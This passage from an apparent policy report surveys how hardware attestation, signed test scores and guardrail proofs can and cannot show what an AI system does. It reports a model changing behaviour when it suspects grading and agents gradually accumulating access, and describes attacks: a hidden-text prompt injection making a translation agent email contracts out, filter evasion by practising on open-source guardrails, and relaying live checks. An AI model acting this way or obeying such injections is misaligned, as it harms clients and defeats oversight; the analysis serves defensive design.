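Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, would leave that to an independent *issuer*, which tests the agent and signs the results. They cite an analysis by the security company Trustwave, which showed that a malicious agent could win tasks through a misleading card without faking its identity. Proof of identity therefore isn't enough, in their view. In their system, an agent first gets an ID whose public keys anyone can look up on a blockchain. The issuer then checks the agent's claims one at a time:

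1. It confirms who created the agent.
2. It sends a new prompt and looks for a watermark in the answer, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the model. This works only if the model's output contains such a watermark.
3. It sends test requests to every tool that the agent says it can use.
4. It runs benchmarks suited to the agent's declared field. The credential records each benchmark's name, version and score, with a link to the full report.

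The sample credential shows an invented score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a set of tests for agents, with separate results for planning, online shopping and operating a computer. A score like this tells a client far more than "likely to succeed at". The client can look up the benchmark, read the report and, with access to the agent, repeat the test. (An issuer could also run the benchmark inside a TEE, so that hardware signs the result.)

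The credential still depends on the issuer. The security proof by Xu and colleagues assumes that issuers do their work correctly, but an issuer has a reason to be generous if the agent's provider pays for the tests. The issuer also selects tests according to the field the agent declares, so a translation agent would be tested on translation but not on whether it can also break into computers.

A score also reflects only how the agent performed on the day of the test. Xu and colleagues therefore add two live checks that one agent can run on another just before handing over a task. The first is a small job with a time limit, such as summarising a new text, looking up the date with one tool and computing a hash with another. The second compares hashes of the conversation so far, to confirm that neither agent has lost track of it.

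The live job shows that something at the other end can do the work, but not that the agent itself did it. An agent could pass the job to a more capable agent and sign the answer, much as an attacker can relay a PAISA announcement from another building. This may not matter to a client that only wants a good translation, but it matters a great deal to a regulator that wants to know what a particular system can do.

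The paper's experiments measured speed and cost. Authentication took seconds, and blockchain fees stayed below one dollar. These figures suggest that the system is practical, but they don't show how well a credential predicts an agent's later performance.

### Descriptions written by the user of a tool

Another way to deal with a biased description is to replace it. An AI application may have access to hundreds of tools through MCP, and the model chooses between them using descriptions written by the tools' publishers. A publisher can word its description so that the model chooses its tool more often than it should.

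*Cartograph* (Agyemang, Agyare and colleagues, 2026) replaces the publisher's tool descriptions. The organisation that deploys the tools has its own language model write a new description of each one, and signs the results. A search index then uses only these new descriptions. The publisher's text may serve as a hint, but the system never copies it word for word.

They tried the system on 374 tools from 22 servers, with 49 sample requests they wrote themselves. The right tool was among the first five results for 81.6% of the requests, compared with 59.2% for a simple keyword search. The descriptions in that test came from a fixed template, which gave all 29 tools on one server the same description, so the result doesn't show that model-written descriptions work better. A language model rewrote the descriptions of only 119 tools. When the researchers combined these with template descriptions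 for the rest, the top-five share fell to 77.6%, because servers with richer descriptions crowded the others out of the top results.

Rewriting removes the publisher's sales language but may leave its false claims in place. If a publisher's hint doesn't mention that a tool uploads every file it opens, the operator's model has no obvious source for this information, and the new description will probably omit it too. Agyemang and colleagues note that the operator's signature does not establish that the tool is harmless. A tool can also change after someone has signed its description.

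The arrangement works as well as it does because the organisation that writes the tool descriptions also relies on them, so a bad description leads its own agents to choose tools badly. With AI disclosure, the operator would describe the system, and regulators or the public would rely on the description. An outside body could write it instead, but would need enough access to the system to do more than rephrase what the operator told it.

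## Which facts about a running AI system can hardware measure and sign?

An outside body that tests an AI system needs to know that the operator keeps running that system. Hardware can help by measuring the system and signing the result, as PAISA does for a thermostat's program. But the program in PAISA's prototype was only 64 kilobytes. An AI server runs several layers of software and a model that can be more than a million times as large as that program, and much of this is loaded after the hardware takes its first measurement.

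### From the firmware to the prompt

When a protected virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the machine's initial memory and includes the hash in the reports it signs. This *launch measurement* covers the operating system but nothing the machine reads from disk later. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains how servers build on this measurement.

| Layer | When it arrives | What can cover it |
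|---|---|---|
| Firmware of the processor and GPU | Before launch | The chips' own measurements |
| System image, including the operating system | At launch | The launch measurement |
| Serving software, which runs the model | Usually after launch | A log of files, or a list of permitted software fixed at launch |
| Model weights | After the serving software starts | A hash that measured software computes or enforces |
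| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions), tools and settings | At any time | The same, if the operator builds it in |
| Requests and answers | Continuously | A signed record of each exchange |

There are two common ways to extend the launch measurement to the serving software. With a file log, the operating system hashes each file as it opens it and adds the hash to a list. It also updates a register that ordinary software can't overwrite:

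new value = H(old value, new entry)

where H is a hash function. A verifier recalculates the register from the log, so nobody can delete an entry unnoticed.

The alternative is to allow only software on a fixed list. Operators usually package serving software in a *container*, which bundles a program with the files it needs. At launch, the hardware records the hash of a policy that lists the permitted containers, and a program inside the machine blocks all others. The launch measurement covers that program, so the verifier can confirm that the blocking is in place.

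The GPU needs a separate check. In the service described in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), the serving software starts only after another program has verified the GPU's report. Users verify that program instead of examining the report themselves.

Weights are harder to measure because they load from disk after launch. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells access to AI models running in TEEs, splits the weights into 4-kilobyte blocks and hashes each block. It then hashes the hashes in groups, and repeats this until a single 32-byte *root hash* is left. Tinfoil puts the root hash into the settings that the operating system receives at launch, so the launch measurement covers it and commits the server to a particular model before any weights load. Whenever the serving software reads a block, the operating system checks it against the root hash and returns an error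 if even one bit differs.

The top layer, which consists of the system prompt and access to tools, is the easiest to hash and to change. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model from the agent created by adding this layer. An operator can change the prompt or the tools without touching the weights. A credential for the running process doesn't show whether they have changed, since it "authenticates the container and not the content".

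A prompt of a few kilobytes takes almost no time to hash. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes that, for each grant application, the hardware sign a record of the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template, the application and the result. The paper also describes a Microsoft service whose published policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. Tools are harder to measure, because a hash of the tool list doesn't cover the code of tools that run on someone else's servers.

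These hashes identify something without describing it. If a model's weights are public, anyone can download them and compute the expected hash. If the weights are secret, the receiver learns only that, in Imamura's phrase, "something with this digest is running", and must trust the developer about what the hash stands for. Even then, comparing the hash with one from an earlier report or test shows whether the operator has changed the model since.

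### Hashing 100 gigabytes

PAISA's board hashed 64 kilobytes in about 1 ms, or 16 ms per megabyte. At that rate, 100 gigabytes of weights would take about 27 minutes. Published timings on server hardware are roughly ten times faster:

| Hardware | Data | Measured time | Time for 100 GB at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAISA's board | 64 KB | 1 ms | 27 min |
| Server with Intel TDX and an Nvidia H100 | 15 GB | 27 s | 3 min |
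| Tinfoil, GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 min 5 s | 2 min 14 s |
| Tinfoil, Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 min 25 s | 2 min 25 s |

The second row comes from PAL\*M, a research prototype. Tinfoil's times include writing a disk image, which the company does once for each version of a model. Each server then checks the image's blocks as it loads them, which made loading from a fast disk about 80% slower.

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) found a much smaller difference. The median loading time was 6.2 seconds with verified data and 5.6 seconds without, and the margin of error included zero difference. Once running, the service took about 0.94% longer than running the model directly, mainly because of communication.

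PAISA hashes a thermostat's whole program for every announcement. A server can't do the same with its model, even if each hash takes only three minutes. In practice, it can hash the weights when they load and repeat that hash in later reports. A report with a fresh nonce and today's date may therefore contain a hash from last month. After the weights are hashed, the receiver relies on the TEE to stop anyone from altering them in memory, so the physical attacks on TEEs matter here too.

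### Tying a test score to a model

A developer may not want to give a tester its weights, and the tester may not want to give the developer the questions, since the developer could train the model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, solve this by having both sides encrypt their material so that only a TEE can read it. The procedure is then:

1. The TEE hashes the model, the test code and the test data.
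2. It runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the test code nor the model can interfere with the measurements.
3. It signs the three hashes together with the score, and publishes the result in a public log.
4. When a user later sends a prompt, a TEE confirms that the loaded model matches the hash in the log. It then signs the prompt, the answer and the score together.

The user learns that the answer came from a model that got this score on this test. (The score is still only a record of one test, and not a limit on what the model can do.)

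The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Nitro Enclaves can't use a GPU, so the model ran on an ordinary processor, in a *quantised* version that stores the weights less precisely to save memory. It produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 for the full-precision model on a GPU.

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but this figure matches their price for the same kind of processor without a TEE. With the TEE, they list $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 they list for the GPU. They expect a version that uses GPUs with TEE support to cut the overhead to as little as five times.

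The design lets a developer test a quantised copy and deploy the full model, with a signed statement that the copy was made from that model. The statement can be true even if the two perform differently. In the prototype, the quantised copy answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly and the full model 58.9%, though a difference in context size also contributed. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the quantised copy might pass when the full model would have failed.

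A developer can also choose which results to show. Imamura, whose similarly named proposal signs audits of secret source code as well as tests of models, points out that a developer might run many audits and publish only the favourable ones. If a model has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck, 20 attempts give it a chance of

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

of passing at least once, and the signature on that one pass would be valid. Imamura recommends that whoever relies on the result should prescribe the test. Because of the cheap attacks on TEEs, Imamura also wants a neutral third party to host the testing machines. The accompanying prototype is modest: it signs the result of a security scan of a Python script, while the version for language models exists only as a description.

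### Signing how a model was made

*Laminator* (2024) introduced the first software framework in which hardware signs the properties of machine-learning models. The framework produces verifiable "property cards", signed counterparts of the information sheets that developers publish about their models and data. It ran all the computation inside one Intel SGX enclave, which was practical for small classifiers but not for language models.

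*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction by combining an Intel TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H100 GPU. When someone requests an operation such as fine-tuning (training an existing model further), the system hashes the original model, the settings and the dataset as it loads them, trains the model and hashes the new model. It then signs all the hashes together with the name of the operation. If the new model's hash also appears in a signed test result and a signed answer, a receiver can trace the answer back to the training data.

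Large datasets need a special kind of hash. Training software usually reads records from disk in random order, and hashing the whole file beforehand would leave time for someone to change it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record d together with its position number as it reads it, and multiplies the results modulo a large prime:

h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n)

Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so random reading does no harm. The position numbers reveal whether someone has swapped two records.

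Here is how much time this took, with datasets on disk where the operation used one:

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| A chat of 50 prompts with the same model | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
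| A single answer from the same model | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

The single answer takes three times as long because the system first hashes all 15 gigabytes of the model. Chantasantitam and colleagues report this overhead as 66% because they divide the extra time by the total time, which gives lower percentages than dividing by the original time. A service can avoid most of this overhead by hashing the weights once at startup, as Duddu and He (2026) do in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*.

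Chantasantitam and colleagues checked the protocol with a program that searches for logical flaws. They found that the protocol met its security goals under their assumptions, which exclude physical attacks. Their experiments were small by current standards. The only model they trained from scratch, GPT-2, has 124 million parameters, and they assume that a model fits in one GPU's memory. Large models require training across many machines, which they leave for future work.

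A signed training record has the same limitation as a hash of secret weights. It shows which dataset the developer used, but someone has to read the dataset to know whether it contained instructions for making weapons.

### Proof that a filter ran

Many operators say their agents have a *guardrail*, a filter that checks requests and answers and blocks unsafe ones. Users can't see whether it is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for operators to prove that it is.

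The operator starts an open-source program, which includes the filter, in a TEE. The TEE measures the program, which then loads the operator's private agent and applies the filter to the agent's work. For each answer, the TEE signs the program's measurement and a hash of the request and answer. The user can compute the expected measurement from the public code and compare it with the signed one. Because the program loads the agent after the measurement, the operator can keep the agent secret, but can also replace it without changing the measurement.

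Jin and colleagues tried modifying the filter's code, the signed report and the answer, and the user's check detected every attempt. Filtering and answering took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, and each attestation added about 100 ms. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour ($0.192 instead of $0.0104), but still only about $140 a month instead of $8.

The filter itself did poorly. On unsafe content, Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 0.59, meaning that 59% of what it flagged was really unsafe, and a recall of 0.54, meaning that it flagged 54% of the unsafe content. The F1 score combines the two:

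F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56

The filter therefore missed 46% of the unsafe content in the test, and a proof that it had run would have been valid every time.

Jin and colleagues warn that their proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". The filter can make mistakes, and they also worry that operators will cheat. The filter has to be open source, so a malicious operator can practise on a copy until harmful answers get through. If the measured program has a bug, the agent might also run commands inside the TEE and bypass the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest letting operators load only prompts, which can't run as code.

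In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, the filter model, Llama Guard, ran at an outside provider, and the program in the TEE sent it messages over the internet. The TEE signed the code that contacted Llama Guard but not the weights that determined its decisions. They leave users to decide whether to trust such providers.

### Records of an agent's actions

A regulator investigating an incident would want to know both what an agent did and which software it ran on. Sokolov proposes linking the two. The agent's software keeps a signed record of each action, its outcome and who authorised it. The TPM security chip then signs the machine's measurements together with a hash of the outcome and the verifier's nonce.

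Sokolov tested four cases:

- An unmodified machine with a new nonce passed.
- A machine with a different model hash failed the comparison with the expected values.
- An old report failed when the verifier sent a new nonce.
- A forged outcome failed when someone attached it to a genuine report.

The TPM was a software emulation, the action record was synthetic and an arbitrary hash stood in for the model, so Sokolov claims only to have shown that the protocol is feasible. A follow-up paper, *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026), ran such records through Veraison, an established open-source verifier, and obtained a signed result. It also found a weakness in how Veraison's reference schemes for TPMs handled the nonce.

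Such a record ties an outcome to a machine, but an investigator usually can't confirm it by running the model again, because a model's output is partly random. The scheme also depends on the agent's software to report every action, since the TPM can't sign a record of an action the software leaves out.

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a common format for a signed receipt for each answer. The receipt contains the model's identity, hashes of the input and output, and data that links the receipt to an attestation. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft that expires on 6 January 2027.

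### What commercial services let outsiders check

Customers have good reason to want evidence of which model a service is running. *AEX* (2026) cites an audit of unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models, and 45.83% of those tested failed a check of the model's identity.

Several companies now sell access to models in TEEs, mostly to assure customers that nobody can read their prompts. Evidence about which model is running is something of a by-product and is often missing. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, examined the encrypted service of the provider Venice. He could verify part of the chain, but not the serving software or the model weights. The gateway also built its code at startup, so the attestation didn't identify the exact program that ran. Bednar still considers this much better evidence than an ordinary provider's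 promise not to keep logs.

A public dashboard, *Is private inference real yet?*, tests several of these services every day. In May 2026 it had 22 entries from four providers, and only one, from Venice, passed all the automated checks required for its type. Many of the others had real gaps, but some failed only because a server was unreachable or a model was no longer available. All six of Tinfoil's entries failed, for instance, although a manual review on the same page rated the company among the better ones. None of the automated checks directly compares the model's weights with an expected hash.

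The dashboard also records that on 5 May 2026, a client program found that a request for DeepSeek-V3.1 had gone to a different model, Qwen3.5-122B. The program detected this by comparing the reported model name with the requested one, so a provider that also falsified the name would have passed that check.

According to NEAR AI (2026), the company that runs the machines usually also verifies their attestation, so customers have to trust its conclusion. In August 2026, NEAR AI added Intel's verification service as an independent check.

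Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for a phone, and in June 2026 Apple extended it to Google's data centres, with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the software for inspection and to keep a permanent ledger of the hardware. Attestation of the most sensitive components relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, which should make a single stolen key less useful. Apple's devices check the attestations and accept only software that Apple has approved.

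Google's Private AI Compute service also uses attestation to connect a user's device, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*. For the first release, however, outsiders had to rely on an auditor's assessment of the design, and Google promised further attestation later. NCC Group's *Public Report Google Private AI Compute Review* covers the architecture and selected components, including attestation between the front-end services and the part that runs the model.

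If a model's provider offers no attestation, a customer can still obtain evidence about the route a request takes. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes a gateway in a trusted execution environment (TEE) that forwards requests to an outside provider and signs a record of each exchange. The gateway worked for 30 live requests to a model listed as gpt-5.5, and verifying the gateway took about 5 ms per session. The record contains the provider's name for the model, but the gateway cannot measure the model itself.

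*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems while they run, and finds that the technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use. That rating assumes a cooperative operator and users with limited skills. None of the 20 is adequate against a state that operates the system itself.

### The facts available for signing

If the TEE is intact, existing systems can sign the facts in the table below. The table also lists what a receiver needs to use each one.

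| Signed fact | What the receiver also needs |
|---|---|
| Which system image and serving software started | Published code or binaries, to compute the expected hash |
| Which model weights the server loaded | The public weights, or the hash from an earlier test |
| Which system prompt and settings measured software loaded | The approved versions, and a way to learn of later changes |
| Which test ran on which model, and with what score | Assurance that the developer did not pick the test or hide other results |
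| Which data and settings went into a training run (for small models so far) | Someone who has examined the data |
| That a named filter program handled an answer | Evidence of how often the filter fails |
| Which answer came from which measured model | The request and answer, to compare with the signed hashes |

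## Why does a measured model not have a fixed list of capabilities?

Hardware can sign facts about an AI server, but those facts don't include a list of what the system can do. A thermostat's manufacturer writes such a list, and a matching hash shows that it still describes the program on the device. An AI operator could also publish a list next to the hash of a model's weights, but no single list would fit that hash, because the same weights can perform very differently depending on the tools, software, instructions and computing time used with them.

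### What a hash leaves out

This problem is older than language models. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) argued that receivers want to know how a program will behave, but attestation shows only which program is running. They have to take the vendor's word for what it does. A signed hash also doesn't reveal the program's bugs, its state while running or its current input.

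Haldar and colleagues thought attestation suited *closed systems* such as cash machines. One manufacturer builds a cash machine to a rigid specification, so the bank knows within tight bounds what it will do. Attestation is harder on ordinary computers because their owners install patches in many combinations. A program with ten optional patches has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions, each with its own hash, and somebody has to decide which are acceptable.

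They proposed a supervising program, similar to the software that runs Java applications. The hardware attests to the supervisor by its hash, as usual. The supervisor analyses the application's code or restricts the application while it runs, for example by refusing arbitrary network connections. They built a prototype and tried it on a peer-to-peer network and a distributed computing project.

In the same year, *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, by Sadeghi and Stüble, proposed attesting a computer's properties instead of its exact software. One such property might be that the computer keeps its programs strictly separate. Computers with different operating systems could share this property, so a film distributor would have no reason to turn away Linux users just because it didn't recognise their software's hashes. A trusted third party would evaluate each configuration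 and certify its properties. Sadeghi and Stüble left open how to evaluate configurations, and conceded that working out properties from a configuration was "difficult, if not impossible" in practice.

Rice's theorem is a theoretical obstacle too. It implies that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will behave in a certain way. The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, and a thermostat's program may be small and orderly enough for one. But a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and there is no established method for reading a list of skills from them.

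The two proposals from 2004 still describe the main options for AI, and neither derives a system's abilities from its hash. Someone can restrict an agent from the outside, as the supervising program does. Or a third party can test the system and vouch for the result, and prototypes can already sign such test scores.

### Devices with few intended uses

A thermostat has a mostly fixed list of capabilities. Its manufacturer wrote the program for a few tasks and knows what each part does. Every thermostat of the same model and version runs that program in the same way, so one description fits them all. Even if malware replaces the program, a thermostat without a microphone cannot record speech.

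Engineers drew the same line when they designed a standard for restricting connected devices. Lear, Droms and Romascanu (2019), in *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification*, also known as RFC 8520, set out a way for manufacturers to describe the network access that a device needs. The process resembles a PAISA announcement:

1. The device sends the local network a web address.
2. Software on the network downloads a description from that address and checks the manufacturer's signature.
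3. The network administrator can then apply the description as a set of rules, so that the router blocks all other traffic.

Their example is a light bulb that people control from a phone. The bulb needs to reach only one online service, so the router can block everything else, such as printers, refrigerators and news sites, without affecting the light. This reasoning depends on the bulb having a specific purpose, which lets the manufacturer list its few intended uses and treat any other use as unintended.

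Lear and colleagues exclude general-purpose computers, because the manufacturer of a laptop can't foresee whom its owner will want to contact. They also exclude devices with only one or two uses if those uses require very broad communication. An AI agent that searches the web would fall into this group even if its only job were to check facts, because its provider could not list in advance the websites it would visit.

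Even a simple device's description has to be tied to that device. In *FIDEM*, Lotto, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2026) explain that devices usually send the web address of their description without proof that it is theirs. A hacked bulb could therefore point to the genuine description of a different product from the same manufacturer, with much wider network access. The signature would be valid, and the router would apply the wrong rules. Their fix makes the device prove that it holds a matching secret, which takes about 5 ms longer than the usual procedure. PAISA avoids this substitution because each manifest contains the public key of the device it describes.

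Even a perfect link between a description and a set of weights would not establish what an AI system can do, because the description might be true of the weights in some settings but not others.

### One hash, two scores

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a convenient example because its weights are public, so anyone can compute their hash. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, reports that the model scored 23.0% on ZeroBench, a difficult set of questions about images, when it used reasoning alone, and 41.0% when it could also write and run Python programs.

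Both tests used the same weights and the maximum reasoning effort, though a minor setting that affects how freely the model chooses among likely words may have differed. A server running either version could sign the same hash of the weights, so someone who received only that hash couldn't tell whether the system would solve about a quarter of the questions or about two fifths.

The receiver could not apply a standard correction for tools either, because the gain from tools varies by benchmark and model. On ZeroBench, the five models with scores on the card gained between 17 and 23 percentage points from Python. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, they gained between 2.0 and 10.4 points. Python also changed the MathVision ranking: the model that scored highest without it, at 95.8%, tied for second when the models could use it.

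Other published comparisons change several things at once. Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos Preview model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The model scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to the summary page *Humanity's Last Exam*. In the test with tools, the model could search the web, open web pages, and run code. That test also used software that condensed the model's working notes every 50,000 tokens, so that it could continue for up to 3 million tokens on one question.

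Web access can also raise a score without making the system better at reasoning, because the answers may be online. The testers therefore blocked websites known to discuss the questions. They also had another model review every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if the review confirmed that the tested model had looked it up.

### Scaffolds, prompts and memory

The program that condenses the notes is part of the *scaffold* (also called a harness), the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and repeated attempts. Without changing the model's weights, the scaffold might divide a long document into sections, send them to the model one by one, have the model check each answer, and then combine the results.

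Changing a model's scaffold can raise its score more than moving to a newer model does. GDP.pdf is a set of 100 tasks based on real-world PDF documents. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 29.8% of them under strict scoring, compared with 24.9% for the best earlier model. It scored 72.7% with an internal harness and 87.6% with Python tools. These higher scores may come partly from more lenient scoring, so the scaffold may have contributed less than the full gap.

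A scaffold can also run several copies of a model at once, so that one can plan a job while others carry out parts of it. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the same generation of models, lists parallel subagents among their features, along with tool use and five levels of reasoning effort.

The system prompt can turn the same model into a translator for one company and a programmer for another. Memory also changes what the model can do, in ways the operator may never see. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, describe agents that read and write stored files and, in some designs, keep information from one session to the next. An agent that has saved a company's passwords and procedures can do things in its second month that it could not do on its first day, even with the same weights and prompt. Kurtz and Krawiecka also warn that agents can gradually accumulate access this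 way, and that rules that check each permission separately can't detect it.

### More computing time

Many models can also spend more or less computing time on the same task. Anthropic's current general-access model, Claude Fable 5.2, has an effort setting that controls this. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives the model's results on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a change to a real software project is good enough to accept. The average task cost $6.72 at the "high" setting and $44.70 at "max", but the model scored lower at "max" than at "xhigh", the setting between them.

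Franzen's figures show that the highest effort setting does not always produce a model's best result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 provides another example. It originally stated that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, at max effort, but Anthropic corrected this to high effort two days later. To measure the most that a model can do, a tester therefore has to try several settings on each kind of task.

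More computing time can also make up for a weaker model. Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2. At max effort, it cost $12.82 per FrontierCode task and nearly matched Fable's score at high effort, according to Franzen. A disclosure rule that covered only the stronger model's weights would therefore miss a system with almost the same ability on these tasks.

Published scores often come from tests with a generous budget. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model scored 65 points on the company's index of general ability, the highest of 74 models, and spent an average of 44 minutes and $26.54 on each task. If an operator stopped every task after five minutes, that score would not describe the operator's service, even though the weights would be the same.

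Making repeated attempts also uses more computation. The ZeroBench results for Kimi K3 use a measure called pass@5, which counts a question as solved if at least one of five attempts is right. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 23% in five attempts and 92% in 50. The extra attempts are useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer. Recognising it is easy if the task is to open a lock or make a program run, and much harder if the task is to give sound medical advice.

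### One model behind two products

The safeguards around a model also affect what its users can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as using the same underlying model. Fable is open to all customers and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has different safeguards, and only approved organisations can use it. A hash of the weights would not distinguish the version that blocks a request to attack a computer network from the version that helps a vetted security team with it.

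One product can also use two sets of weights. When Fable 5's safeguards flagged a message, the service could pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic stated that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it happened in about 8% of its test tasks, mostly scientific questions. The statement "this service runs Fable 5" would have been wrong for those tasks.

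The product's measured abilities depend on how testers score it. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when an older model answered the questions Fable 5 had refused. It ranked much lower when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. Each method is reasonable, because a customer wants to know how well the whole service works, while a regulator may want to know what the model could do if somebody removed the safeguards.

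### Why a test shows a minimum

Completing a task in a fair test shows that a system can do it, but failing doesn't show that it can't, because the tester may, for example, have used a poor prompt, left out a helpful tool or stopped too early. Kimi K3 failed 77% of the ZeroBench questions when tested without Python, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the model could not be made to solve them.

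Even a long run of failures proves less than it seems to. Suppose a model fails at a dangerous task 100 times in a row. If its true success rate were 3%, the chance of this happening would be

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

so the test can't confidently rule out a rate just below 3%. But at a rate of 3%, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation also assumes that the attacker uses the same scaffold as the tester, and a better scaffold could raise the rate.

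Evaluators' conclusions reflect this imbalance. METR, an organisation that assesses AI models, examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and concluded that it was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked (METR, 2026). METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought this unlikely. Evaluators have to rely more on judgement for the second conclusion because it covers everything the model might do with more time and better tools, while the first rests largely on something the model did.

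Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a similar pattern. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It held the second judgement "with some uncertainty".

The minimum applies only to the tasks in the test. A high score on a set of programming problems proves that a system can solve those problems, but not that it can do a programmer's job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

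Models may also underperform on purpose. Hacker News' *System Card*, a forum summary of Fable 5's documentation, reports that the model sometimes changes its behaviour when it suspects it is being graded.

New abilities can also appear in areas that nobody targeted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's report that Fable 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at controlling robots, "even for robotics tasks on which it has never explicitly been trained". On one public test with a simulated two-armed robot, it did better than most AI systems built specifically for robots. Unlike a thermostat manufacturer, whose engineers had to add every function, an AI developer may find out about a skill only by testing for it, so a list of capabilities can go out of date even if nobody changes the model.

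### The same bytes with a new purpose

The operator or user causes all these differences by changing something around the model. An outsider can also redirect an agent through *prompt injection*, without changing any of the software or settings that the hardware measured.

Suppose a translation agent has one tool for opening a client's documents and another for emailing finished translations. A client uploads a contract with a sentence in white text on a white background. The sentence instructs the agent to email the company's other contracts to an outside address, and the agent does so. A verifier then requests an attestation with a fresh nonce. The agent still passes because the operating system, weights, system prompt and list of tools all match their expected hashes.

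The attack resembles the one on the motion detector, in which data caused the device to report to a stranger. But that attacker needed a programming flaw to overwrite the address in the device's memory, whereas the translation agent has to read documents and act on text to do its job. Zhou (2026) points out in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* that tool definitions and user text are both just sequences of tokens inside the model. The hardware does not mark which sentences are orders and which are material to translate.

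Injection works very well against unprotected agents. Zhou cites a dataset of recorded attacks in which two kinds of injection, planting false information and inserting phishing links, succeeded in every trial against undefended agents. Operators can add filters and other defences, so the rate should be lower in a well-protected service.

Checking each action separately may not help either. The agent has permission to open contracts and send emails. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that a series of individually authorised steps can have a result that nobody approved. If the agent can also store notes, the false instruction could stay in its memory and affect later clients.

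A signed record of inputs and outputs could show where the instruction came from, but only after the contracts have left the company. Zhou proposes linking hashes of each exchange in a chain so that investigators can find the step where the malicious text entered.

### Measuring the tool list as well

A defender of attestation could reply that the measurements in these examples cover too little. If the tools, prompt and budget affect what a system can do, the operator should freeze them and measure them too. The receiver would then have a hash of the whole configuration instead of just the weights.

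Zhou has worked this out for tools. Each agent gets a certificate that contains the hash

H = SHA-256({(idᵢ, versionᵢ, hᵢ, Pᵢ)})

where SHA-256 is a common hash function, hᵢ is a hash of the code of tool i, and Pᵢ is the set of permissions for that tool. The list has a standard form, as a signed agent card does. Whenever the agent asks for access to something, a verifier recalculates the hash from the agent's current tools. If it differs from the one in the certificate, the verifier refuses access until a person or organisation approves the change.

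Suppose a programming agent has a certificate for writing and testing code, and then adds a web browser from an online marketplace. The agent's program and model have not changed, so an attestation that covered only those would still pass. But the hash of the tool list has changed, so the agent loses its access. The basic version of the whole check takes about 97 microseconds, so it would hardly slow an agent down.

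The method has two gaps. If a tool's code is secret, the hash covers only its public description (its name, version and interface), so the publisher could change what the tool does without changing the hash. Zhou also leaves memories and user preferences out of the hash because they change in every session and would constantly invalidate the certificate.

An operator could go further than Zhou and freeze the other parts too:

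| Frozen part | What the receiver gains | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
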